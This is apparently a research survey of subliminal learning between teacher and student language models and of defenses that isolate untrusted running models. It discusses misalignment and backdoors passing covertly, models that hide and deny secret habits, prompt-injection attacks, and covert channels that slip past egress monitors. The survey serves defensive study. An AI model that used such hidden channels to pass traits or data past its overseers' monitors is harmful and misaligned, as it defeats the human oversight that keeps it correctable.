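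Steering did better, with a vector trained directly on the random network's examples matching the student's $R^2$ of 0.39. But when the experimenters added 0.5 to every input, so that the numbers fell between those used in training, the vector's score dropped to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. In the letter task, the vector never produced a correct answer when the count was above 10, the highest in its training data, while the student was right 11.1% of the time. These students had therefore learned something that a single vector at one layer did not reproduce, which is evidence against steering vectors as a complete explanation of subliminal learning.

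The letter-counting skill did not transfer between model families. A Nemotron model, from Nvidia, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. It scored 80.9% after direct training, so it was able to learn the skill.

### Text, probabilities and the teacher's scores

The results from the random network suggest that logits carry much more than text, but the difference is smaller for simpler traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* reports a leakage score of 0.55 when students saw the teacher's full probabilities and 0.51 when they saw only its most likely token at each position. A preference for one word may take so little information to pass on that the extra detail in the logits hardly helps.

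Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of learning from a misaligned teacher. They made each teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on one kind of harmful answer, such as harmful medical advice, then trained students on harmless prompts. Some students imitated the teacher's text, and others matched its full probability distribution at each token of that text. In the third method, on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student wrote.

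Misalignment passed from teacher to student in all three cases, but least strongly through fine-tuning on text. On-policy distillation passed on about as much misalignment as matching the teacher's full distribution, even though it gave the student only one number per token. The amount of data a student receives from its teacher is therefore a poor guide to how much of a trait the student will acquire. Askin and colleagues also kept the same teacher but changed the texts on which it supervised the student. This changed the overall amount of misalignment, but the teacher still determined which subjects and tasks were most affected.

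Influence also depends on the number of examples, but not proportionally. Tang and colleagues varied the amount of text in their on-policy experiments, using teachers and students with the same base model. After 5,024 samples, every student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than its control did, with median increases of 9 to 31 percentage points depending on the animal. The medians peaked at 16 to 43 points, after 20,000 to 60,000 samples. The average effect per sample is therefore much higher for a short training run than for a long one.

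For the French backdoor, Dubiński and colleagues also scored each number sequence by its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the base model, and kept only the highest-scoring half. This selection works like a better code, because it removes the sequences that reveal the least about the teacher. It also makes the experiment less like ordinary distillation, in which nobody selects the data for a hidden trait.

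### When more outputs stop helping

In Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment, the student learns to recognize digits by matching three meaningless outputs of its teacher. Li and colleagues explain why the number of these outputs should matter. If $g$ is the list of $d$ numbers in the last hidden layer, the $k$ meaningless outputs are $Wg$, where $W$ is a $k \times d$ matrix. In their formula for the student's progress, the effect of imitation depends on the product $W^T W$, whose rank is at most $k$. With three outputs and a hidden layer of 512, a training example can therefore correct the student along only three of 512 directions in that layer. With many random outputs, $W^T W$ comes close to a multiple of the identity, so a training example can correct the student along all of them.

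Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, measured how much influence passes by varying the number of meaningless outputs. The student's accuracy stopped rising, at about 92.6%, once there were about 256 outputs, roughly half the number of units in the hidden layer.

This plateau may not be the channel's limit. With the paper's standard settings, the teachers themselves recognized about 94% of digits, so the students had almost no room left to improve on this test. On a harder task, the students' accuracy might have kept rising with more outputs.

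Language models have far more outputs than this threshold. Chauhan and Shah note that the models' vocabularies are typically 6 to 32 times as large as their hidden layers, which would mean the number of outputs doesn't limit the channel. But they stress that this extrapolates from a small network, that several features of language models could change the bottleneck, and that they did not measure saturation in a language model.

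Chauhan and Shah's other experiments separate the information in a teacher's outputs from what a student learns. On real images of digits, a teacher's three meaningless outputs carried about 1.84 of a possible 3.32 bits of information on which digit the image showed. The researchers then averaged the outputs of five teachers that had started from different random weights. The average still carried 1.84 bits, but the accuracy of a student trained on it fell from 64.3% to 19.8%.

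They also calculated that 1.89 bits, a slightly different estimate of the same quantity, would allow an accuracy of at most 78.5%. This limit applies to someone who has to guess the digit from the three outputs alone. It does not apply to the student, which sees the image when it is tested and has learned from the teacher's responses to hundreds of thousands of noise images. The accuracy of 92.6% with more outputs is also consistent with the limit, since more outputs can carry more bits. Therefore, 1.84 bits is not the capacity of the training channel. But the comparison shows that two signals with equal information about the digits can have very different effects on a student.

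### Reading a table of traits as a channel

Most experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also looked at what happens to other traits. They gave teachers one of 30 favorite colors, animals or cities, trained a student on each teacher's output, and measured how much the probability of all 30 answers had changed. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, the entry in their table is

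$$M(z, z') = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

Students often shifted more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait, and in 508 of those, at least one such answer belonged to the same group as the trait, such as shades of red or cities in one region.

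A channel in Shannon's sense is defined by the probability of each answer for each teacher. This table gives changes in log-probability instead, and a large gain can still leave an answer improbable. Zhao and Zhong calculated these probabilities for some of their students by dividing each answer's probability by the total for all 30. The student of a teacher that loved vermilion gave 83% to scarlet, 17% to red and almost nothing to vermilion. The student of a teacher that loved scarlet gave 90% to scarlet and 9% to red. Someone who saw a single answer of "scarlet" could rule out most colors but could not easily tell these two teachers apart.

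A simplified example shows how to calculate the information. Suppose there are $K = 16$ equally likely traits, and an experimenter trains many students and uses one fixed test to name the trait of each one's teacher. The test is right 60% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other 15 traits. With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the mutual information between the teacher's trait and the test result is

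$$\log_2 K - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1) = 4 - 0.97 - 1.56 \approx 1.47$$

bits per training run, where $h$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This is the same expression that gave 3.14 bits for an error rate of 10%.

Evenly spread errors are the worst case for a given accuracy. If the errors fall on only a few related traits, as they tended to do in the experiments, each result rules out more possibilities:

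| Test right 60% of the time; when wrong, it names | Bits per training run |
|---|---|
| Any of the 15 other traits, equally often | 1.47 |
| One of three related traits, equally often | 2.40 |
| Always the same neighboring trait, different for each teacher | 3.03 |

Accuracy alone can therefore understate how much information a channel carries. If each teacher trait always produced the same wrong trait in the student, and no two teacher traits produced the same one, accuracy would be zero but the channel would carry all four bits, because anyone with a table of these pairings could work out the teacher's trait from the student's.

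An accuracy of 60% is generous if an analyst guesses the teacher's trait by choosing the one to which the student gives the highest probability. In three of the number experiments with Qwen, the teacher's trait ranked first among the 30 answers for 12 colors, 4 animals and 3 cities. These results don't yet give a reliable figure in bits, because Zhao and Zhong trained only one student for each trait in each setting, so an analyst can't tell which differences come from the teacher and which from chance in training. If all 16 students in the example gave different results, the channel would look perfect even if the results were random. An experimenter would need to train several students for each trait and check the test on students not used to design it.

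### Why 1.47 bits is a lower bound

If repeated experiments did yield 1.47 bits, the channel's capacity would be at least that high for the same kind of teacher, data and training. It could be much higher, because capacity is the maximum over every way of encoding the signal, and the experiment tried only one. The number of traits also limits the result, so an experiment with 16 traits cannot demonstrate more than four bits, even if the channel could carry thousands.

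Researchers have already increased the influence that passes by changing how the teacher is given its trait. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector to produce a bias and added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote. This passed on biases more strongly and reliably, and on a wider range of topics, than an instruction did. Choosing the training data can also increase it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested replacing some examples during training with new ones chosen according to the student's current state. With the same amount of data, this gave higher preference rates than random replacement in all six combinations of model and trait.

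A fixed test of behavior may also miss some of what the student received. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, connected students trained on number sequences to an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favorite animal more often. Some traits never appeared in the pictures, but the researchers could identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights, including students whose pictures showed no sign of it.

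Researchers can also look for a higher capacity by sending several traits at once, though the amounts don't simply add up. Zhao and Zhong told teachers to love two colors and compared their students with a student whose teacher was told to love two unnamed colors. When the two colors had similar effects on the teacher's activations, both became more probable than in the comparison student in 22 of 50 cases. When the effects pointed in opposite directions, this happened in 17 of 50 cases, and often one color became more probable while the other became less probable.

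Counting the sender's possible choices gives limits far above anything these experiments have shown. In the number experiments, each student trained on 10,000 answers of ten numbers each, from 00 to 99. A sender free to choose every number could put $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits into each one, or about 664,000 bits into the whole training set. An experiment that tests which of 30 traits was passed on can show at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits.

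An experiment could test part of the gap by using a signal that isn't a recognizable trait. The experimenter could steer a teacher with one of about a million random vectors, train a student on numbers the steered teacher generates, and try to identify the vector from the student's activations. If this worked reliably, it would demonstrate a capacity of nearly 20 bits per training run, even if the student's answers seemed normal.

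## Experiments on narrowing the training channel

A developer can try to narrow the channel from teacher to student by changing the training data, the training procedure or the student's base model. Some of these defenses lower the channel's capacity to carry any trait. Others block one known trait but leave the channel open to others. Experiments rarely show which kind a defense is, because experimenters usually test only traits they chose themselves. Most experiments also use small models and test harmless traits, such as a fondness for dolphins, in place of dangerous ones.

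### Filtering ordinary text

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that filters can do little against a trait spread thinly over ordinary text. They told a teacher model to write with sympathy for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to keep its answers short. The teacher answered requests from Alpaca, a public training set of about 52,000 requests. The researchers deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, such as "British" or "sterling", and every answer in which a judging model found any trace of sympathy. What remained looked like data for teaching a model to be concise, but student models trained on it often named the target as their favorite, while students of a neutral teacher almost never did.

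The researchers tried eleven defenses on these data, including a control that deleted a tenth of the answers at random. Others looked for unusual word frequencies, suspicious themes or statistical outliers. The best-informed filter, a judging model that was given the target, the teacher and an explanation of how the attack worked, flagged at most 5.8% of the answers. These kinds of filter were not weak in general, since they caught every example of an older attack that planted a strange trigger word.

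The table shows how often two OpenAI students named the target, averaged over the four targets. Their teacher was Google's Gemma 3.

| Defense | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a tenth of the answers at random | 57% | 60% |
| Informed judging model | 52% | 50% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 39% | 33% |

Rewriting removed about a third of the effect in one student and almost half in the other, so Draganov and colleagues' description of the reductions as marginal is fair only for the filter. Rewriting was also unreliable, since GPT-4.1 mini named the United Kingdom more often after the rewriting (52%) than after the control (36%).

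*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post by the same group, gives examples of answers that passed the filters. When a prompt asked for a metaphor for winter, the pro-British teacher wrote "A grey, tweed cloak." The pro-Catholic teacher compared homework to a thorny crown. Both are sensible replies, so a filter is unlikely to delete them, but training on thousands of such answers adds up their slight biases.

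Stricter filtering sometimes shifted the preference to a related target instead of removing it. Student models of the pro-Stalin teacher often preferred Lenin, and filtered data about Catholicism produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. A filter aimed at one target may barely reduce the channel's capacity and mainly change which trait is transmitted. Even a classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained on real examples of all four attacks stopped only the pro-Stalin attack.

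### Giving the teacher fewer choices

The choice of questions has a clearer connection to capacity. Draganov and colleagues sorted the Alpaca requests by how many different answers would be acceptable. A student trained on 5,000 pro-Catholic answers to the most open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth of the time for one trained on 5,000 such answers to moderately open-ended requests. We would expect this if requests with more acceptable answers have more capacity. Dropping open-ended requests should narrow the channel for every trait, but it also removes much of what developers want from a teacher.

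Clean data can dilute the influence, but only if they make up a larger share of the total. In the same study, 2,000 affected examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones passed on the influence as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) replaced up to a fifth of a teacher's answers with the student's own, and the student lost useful skill along with the unwanted preference. Using fewer distinct examples sacrificed much less skill. Training 16 times on 1,000 answers instead of once on 16,000 cut the student's preference for the teacher's animal from 34% to 2% and kept its gains in mathematics.

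### Why results on paraphrasing differ

Studies of paraphrasing seem to contradict one another, largely because they differ in what gets rewritten and by whom. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had the biased teacher write the paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, about 15 times each. A judging model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained a student with the same base model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

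The student of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the student of a neutral paraphraser. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was too uncertain to count. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Blank and colleagues reproduced transfer through paraphrases with a Llama model and a preference for tigers, and found that a single steering vector mediated the transfer.

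So a teacher can pass on a preference through its wording even when the meaning is fixed, although Gisler and colleagues didn't have people check the paraphrases. Their experiment doesn't test whether a trustworthy model can remove the preference by rewording the teacher's answers, because the untrusted teacher chose the final words.

Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing just the questions helped. This leaves the teacher's choices intact but changes the context in which the student learns them, which can disrupt fragile forms of transfer. But the method is not dependable. When Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues reworded the instructions around mathematics problems in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), many students still picked up the trait.

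Having a different model rewrite the answers comes with a guarantee. Let $T$ be the teacher's trait, $Y$ its answers and $Y'$ the rewritten answers. If the rewriting model learns about the trait only from $Y$, then

$$I(T;Y') \leq I(T;Y)$$

so rewriting cannot add information about the teacher, whatever the trait is. But the inequality doesn't say how much information rewriting removes. A faithful paraphrase of "a grey, tweed cloak" still has to mention tweed.

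Prasanna and colleagues measured what is lost in the removal. The teacher was a Qwen model that was good at mathematics and had a favorite animal. Llama 3.3 70B was the student and also did the rewriting.

| What the student rewrote before training | Student names the teacher's animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Questions | 22% | 78% |
| Answers, a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
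| Answers, all at once | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting the questions didn't reduce the student's gains in mathematics, but it left most of the preference in place. Rewriting whole answers nearly eliminated the preference but also removed much of the gain in mathematics, partly because the rewritten solutions were often much shorter. The developer wants the student to learn how the teacher reasons, and replacing the teacher's wording removes some of that reasoning.

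### Holding the student close to its base model

Developers can also leave the data alone and restrict how the student changes during training. Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$L = L_{\text{fit}} + \lambda(t)\, D(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}})$$

Here $L_{\text{fit}}$ is the usual loss for imitating the teacher's text, and $D$ is the relative entropy between the two models' predictions for each token of that text. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The researchers call this liminal training.

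The penalty was tested on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning written by teachers with a favorite animal, students were on average 3.32 percentage points more likely to name that animal, and their accuracy in mathematics rose by 23.0 points. With the penalty, the increases were 0.85 and 22.2 points. Results varied widely between models. Most of the transfer occurred in one Gemma model, where the penalty reduced it from 13.3 points to 4.1. In a Llama model, the penalty reduced the gain in mathematics by 7.3 points.

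Another experiment showed that timing mattered a lot. A teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and a small Qwen student learned from its solutions. With ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over the course of training, and solved 59.1% of the problems.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
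| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading out | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Before training, the student had a French rate of 5.5% and an accuracy of 29.3%. French is a visible trait that a filter could easily catch, so this experiment is better evidence about separating skill from style than about hidden signals.

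The penalty needs no description of the trait because it applies to every departure from the base model's predictions. In that respect it resembles fuzzy time, which weakened many timing channels at once. The penalty probably lowers the channel's capacity but sets no fixed limit on it, since a student can still move far from the base model once the penalty has faded. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to test misalignment but could not reliably get it to pass to their students in the first place, so their work does not show whether the penalty would stop it.

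### Fencing off a known trait

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* proposes a narrower restriction, called corridor regularization. The developer first writes test questions with answers that do or don't express the trait. By comparing the base model's answers with and without an instruction to have the trait, the developer finds weights $w$ that turn the model's log-probabilities $\ell$ for these answers into a single number:

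$$\delta = w \cdot (\ell_{\text{student}} - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

This number rises as the student starts to answer as if it had received the instruction. Training adds no penalty while $\delta$ stays between $-h$ and $h$. Outside this range, it adds a penalty proportional to $(|\delta| - h)^2$.

The main test trained a student on number sequences from a Qwen teacher instructed to be malicious. After ordinary training, 29.55% of the student's answers were malicious, compared with 6.45% when the corridor was used, and the student's accuracy on the number task was the same. The corridor also reduced a preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy on the animal data by about four points, although only one of the five preferences had transferred strongly without it.

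The same study compared the corridor with a relative-entropy penalty. The penalty brought the rate of malicious answers below the corridor's only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by 12.3 points. But the comparison used penalties of fixed strength, and Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a penalty concentrated at the start of training preserves more of the student's skill.

The corridor blocks a known trait by restricting the student's changes in one direction. The student can still change in all others, so the corridor has little effect on the channel's total capacity. Developers can combine corridors, and a pair for owls and malice worked when tested together. But someone has to think of each trait and write questions about it.

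A control experiment leaves some doubt about why the method works. When the researchers shuffled the animal labels on the answers before calculating $w$, the corridor still cut the owl preference from 15.4% to 2.6%. The corridor from the correct labels cut it to 2.0%, and one in a random unrelated direction left it at 13.0%. Perhaps restraining almost any change in how a student talks about animals is enough to reduce the preference. If so, a corridor may also restrain traits close to the one the developer targeted.

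### Looking for a trait nobody has named

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method, STIFLE, that needs no prior knowledge of the trait. The developer has one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The teacher's trait should change every copy in much the same way, but the changes from learning skills should vary in size between copies because the tasks need different skills.

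Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights caused by dataset $j$, let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change, and let $S$ be the table of variances and covariances across datasets. The estimated trait direction is proportional to

$$S^{-1} \bar\Delta$$

which favors consistent changes over large ones. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill. The average change is five times larger for the skill. But these two sets of changes are uncorrelated, so the formula simply divides each average by its variance, which gives 50 for the trait and less than 0.5 for the skill.

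The researchers tested this on ten tasks, including lists of minerals, summaries of news stories and everyday reasoning questions. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the student's weights. This suppressed the teacher's favorite animal with almost no loss of performance. When they instead pushed the weights far along the same direction, the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait.

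STIFLE returns a direction even when the teacher has no unwanted trait, so a person has to find out what the direction does. The developer then needs a behavioral test to decide how much of it to remove. The method therefore helps developers identify an unknown trait, but it does not lower the channel's capacity.

It can also miss traits that affect some datasets much more than others. The researchers argue that such traits are less worrying because students don't acquire them reliably. Backdoors may be an exception, since a backdoor can be dangerous even if it rarely shows. The researchers leave backdoors to future work. All their experiments used one Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and the traits they studied were preferences for animals.

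### Choosing a different base model

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's is an effective defense against trait transfer through number sequences. To make transfer between different models more likely, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* trained each student on the 10,000 sequences, out of 40,000, that its base model associated most strongly with the trait. A Qwen student of a malicious Qwen teacher gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time, while Qwen students of Llama and Gemma teachers did so less than 0.5% of the time.

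This protection can disappear when the training data is ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues trained three more students on the Gemma 3 teacher's pro-Reagan answers. Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 74% of the time, but Gemma 4 12B, which is from the teacher's own family, did so only 6% of the time. For Catholicism, the rates were 12% for Qwen, 40% for Llama and 38% for Gemma.

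This is probably because the two kinds of data rely on different associations. People connect tweed with Britain, so any model trained on human writing can learn that connection. The link between owls and certain numbers is mostly specific to one model. Using a different base model mainly lowers the capacity of the part of the channel that depends on such model-specific associations, while the part based on common knowledge stays open.

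Readers of *Subliminal Learning Across Models* disputed whether the second kind should count as subliminal learning. One preferred to call it subtle generalization and expected a good monitor to catch it. Another tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a redacted copy of the post and 1,000 examples from each dataset. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia when the answer was Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. A capable model can therefore find some of these signals, which no one has managed with the numbers, but detection this unreliable is a weak basis for a filter.

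### What an audit can detect

If a developer can't close the channel, an audit might at least show whether a trait has passed. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* argues that the right audit depends on which part of the network carries the trait. It compares three cases:

| Case | What carries the trait | Check before training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|---|
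| Small digit-recognition network | Inner layers | Works | Possible, but less necessary |
| Preference for one word | Overlap between words' output vectors | Fails | Finds words that became too probable |
| Agreeing with false statements | Mostly inner layers | Too weak to rely on | No reliable method found |

The check before training compares the student's first update with the change that gave the teacher its trait. If the two point in similar directions, the trait should transfer to the student. In the digit network, the similarity score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the later transfer. But calculating it requires the teacher's weights from before and after it acquired the trait, so a developer who buys answers from another company could not run the check.

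The check fails for a language model's preference for one word, because that preference transfers whether or not the models share starting weights. In one experiment, the student never trained on the company name being tested, yet its probability of writing that name rose to an average of 0.40 across the names tested. An auditor who compares the student with its base model can find the preferred word and edit that word's output vector to remove the preference.

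Sycophancy was much harder to find. The teacher tended to agree with users' false statements, and the experimenters excluded words of agreement and correction from the student's training. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four audits missed it in two families of models. An auditor who only scanned for unusually probable words would have missed the sycophancy, because there was no single suspicious word to find.

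Questioning the student works better for simple traits than for conditional ones. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned students with a plain pro-Reagan bias, a judging model flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on students trained to favor Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. An automated auditor that held longer conversations barely distinguished either kind of student from a clean model.

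The channel can also help an auditor investigate the teacher. Prasanna and colleagues used ordinary chat questions to distill 14 models, which other researchers had trained to have a secret habit and deny it, each into the model it was trained from. In response to direct questions about hidden goals, the teachers disclosed the habit in 22% of answers on average and the students in up to 65%. A smaller student with a different base model reached only 18%. These teachers had learned to deny their habits without needing to recognize an audit. A teacher that can recognize audits might pass on that ability too.

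## Isolating a running model that is not trusted

A developer can hold back training data and test a student before anyone relies on it. But a running model's output often reaches its receiver within seconds, and the receiver may be able to send email or move money. Designs for isolating a running model restrict the form of its output, where the output can go, or the machine the model runs on. Many of them come from work on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. An agent that follows such instructions behaves like an untrusted model, so some of these designs also help against models that are untrusted for other reasons.

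### Labels and a quarantined model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an arrangement of two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model that has no tools. If the plan requires an email address from a document, the quarantined model finds the address and the surrounding program stores it in a variable. The privileged model can then have the program send an email to the address in that variable without seeing the contents, so an instruction hidden in the document can't reach the privileged model.

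This arrangement has two weaknesses. If the quarantined model supplies the wrong address, the privileged model will use it without detecting the error. The privileged model also can't plan any step that depends on the document's contents, a limit that *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) discusses.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses both with FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES attaches labels to data that record whether the data are trusted and who may read them. Combined data keep the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both. Before every tool call, ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy. For example, the policy can require that a message's recipient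 come from trusted data but allow its text to come from the web.

When the planner needs information about an untrusted text, it can send the quarantined model a question with a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The program that samples the model's tokens permits only those answers. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the question is whether any email requests a meeting, and the planner receives only the yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the program copies them into the calendar without showing them to the planner.

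### How much a fixed answer can carry

An answer chosen from eight labels can carry at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. In 1,000 calls, the quarantined model can produce at most

$$8^{1000} = 2^{3000}$$

different sequences of answers, so it can pass at most 3,000 bits to the planner.

The count of possible outcomes has to include everything the planner can observe. If a call can also fail, there are nine outcomes. If the planner can tell a fast answer from a slow one, each label counts as two outcomes.

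| What the planner observes in each call | Possible outcomes | Bits per call, at most | Bits in 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight labels | 8 | 3 | 3,000 |
| One of eight labels, or a failure | 9 | 3.17 | 3,170 |
| One of eight labels, fast or slow | 16 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Free text of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | $10^{500}$ | 1,661 | 1.66 million |

The limit of 3,000 bits therefore holds only if timing and failures carry no information. The program can ensure this by releasing every answer after the same delay and replacing every failure with one of the eight labels.

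Fixed labels also prevent the sender from choosing its own words, which matters because even a neutral-looking prompt can shift a running model's answers. But 3,000 bits would still hold more than twenty 128-bit encryption keys, and by the strategic confinement argument a single well-chosen bit can do serious harm. The limit also applies only to what the planner reads. In the calendar example, the meeting details bypass the planner as free text. If another agent later reads the calendar, it receives a message with no such limit.

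### What FIDES and CaMeL cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated applications, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy, and never against FIDES with it. Without attacks, FIDES with its policy completed an average of 50% of the tasks across the four applications, while the ordinary agent completed 84% without a policy and 42% with one. Using o1, a stronger model, increased FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with a policy from 8 to 16 percentage points.

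The tested version did not enforce fixed answer types because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The limit on bits follows from counting and needs no experiment, but these results don't show how much useful work an agent can do under that limit.

FIDES's formal guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. FIDES stops an agent from copying secret data directly to a place where an outsider can read it, but the outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The guarantee doesn't cover timing either. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read secret data could use almost no tools with visible effects.

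CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the user's request into a program before reading any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and checks where each value came from and who may read it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two side channels in CaMeL, one of which leaked information through errors.

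The drop in completed tasks was much larger in a test by Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*. With GPT-4.1 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 38% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 83% for an unprotected agent. The two tests used different models and conditions, and Hempel and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so neither test gives a reliable estimate for other settings.

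Low attack rates on a fixed benchmark should also be treated with caution, because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to defeat these particular defenses. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools for agents, point to twelve earlier defenses, most of which had reported attack rates near zero. Attacks adapted to those defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Those defenses relied on models to recognize or resist malicious text, whereas FIDES and CaMeL enforce rules in ordinary code, which may be harder to defeat. Narisetty and colleagues found some support for this in a test of Progent, another system that checks tool calls. Their adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and a standard one 4.2%, but they tried only one kind of adapted attack on one small model.

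### A monitor for outgoing messages

FIDES can let an agent put untrusted text in a message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to remove hidden information from messages before the agent sends them. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the monitor, and he chose the tests.

The monitor processes each text in a fixed order. These are the main steps:

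1. Normalization removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts data fields in a standard order.
2. A scanner estimates how much hidden information the message could carry.
3. Rewriting replaces synonyms and some grammatical variants with one standard form. Alternatively, a language model rephrases the whole message.
4. Paced release keeps messages at least a fixed interval apart.

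A capacity ledger uses the scanner's estimates to limit how many bits can pass to each destination. Each destination has an allowance that refills at a set rate, and the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages once the allowance runs out. If it refilled at one bit per minute, at most 1,440 bits could pass in a day, provided the scanner's estimates were never too low.

Metere wrote fifteen encoders that hide random bits in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, and decoders to recover them. He measured the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. With every relevant stage switched on, it was zero for fourteen encoders. The other hid bits in the average brightness of images, which the monitor can't standardize completely without ruining the images. Rounding brightness to eight levels limits this channel to three bits per image.

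The default setting is much weaker because several stages only log what they find, so as not to damage legitimate messages. This setting closed five of nine ways of hiding data in text and left the other four completely open, although the monitor flagged every attempt. Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2% across a slightly larger set of text channels.

A result of zero means only that the decoder tested recovered nothing, and another might succeed. In one image test, a setting that defeated a simple encoder had no effect on a slightly modified one. Metere chose a stricter default that stops both, but acknowledges that an encoder modified further would still get through. He excluded rephrasing by a language model from the measurements because its output varies from run to run.

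Metere's result for timing is also too optimistic. A minimum interval between messages prevents a sender from signaling with short gaps, but the sender can still signal with longer ones. If a message may leave once a minute, the sender can encode up to 1,440 bits a day by choosing whether to send one each minute. To hide these choices, the system would have to send a dummy message whenever the sender doesn't send one, which Metere's monitor does only as an option.

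Even perfect rewriting would preserve the message's meaning, so an untrusted model could still convey information through its choices, such as which of several sensible products it recommends.

### Verifying which model wrote the text

Inference verification checks that an answer came from the intended model. Rinberg and colleagues designed their method for an attacker who has taken over the computer that runs the model. The system logs every request and answer, and a separate server recomputes a random sample of the answers from a recorded seed. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the method left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity to leak data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model, which would otherwise take a day of ordinary traffic, would then take more than 200 days.

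Random checks can catch persistent tampering even if the server examines few answers. If it checks 1% of them and an attacker tampers with 300, the chance that it checks none of those is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

This calculation assumes that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will choose. If the choice is predictable, the attacker can tamper with the answers it won't choose.

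The method doesn't restrict what the model itself would write, so its main use with an untrusted model is to tie the output to a known set of weights. The developer can then be confident that the running model is the one tested earlier.

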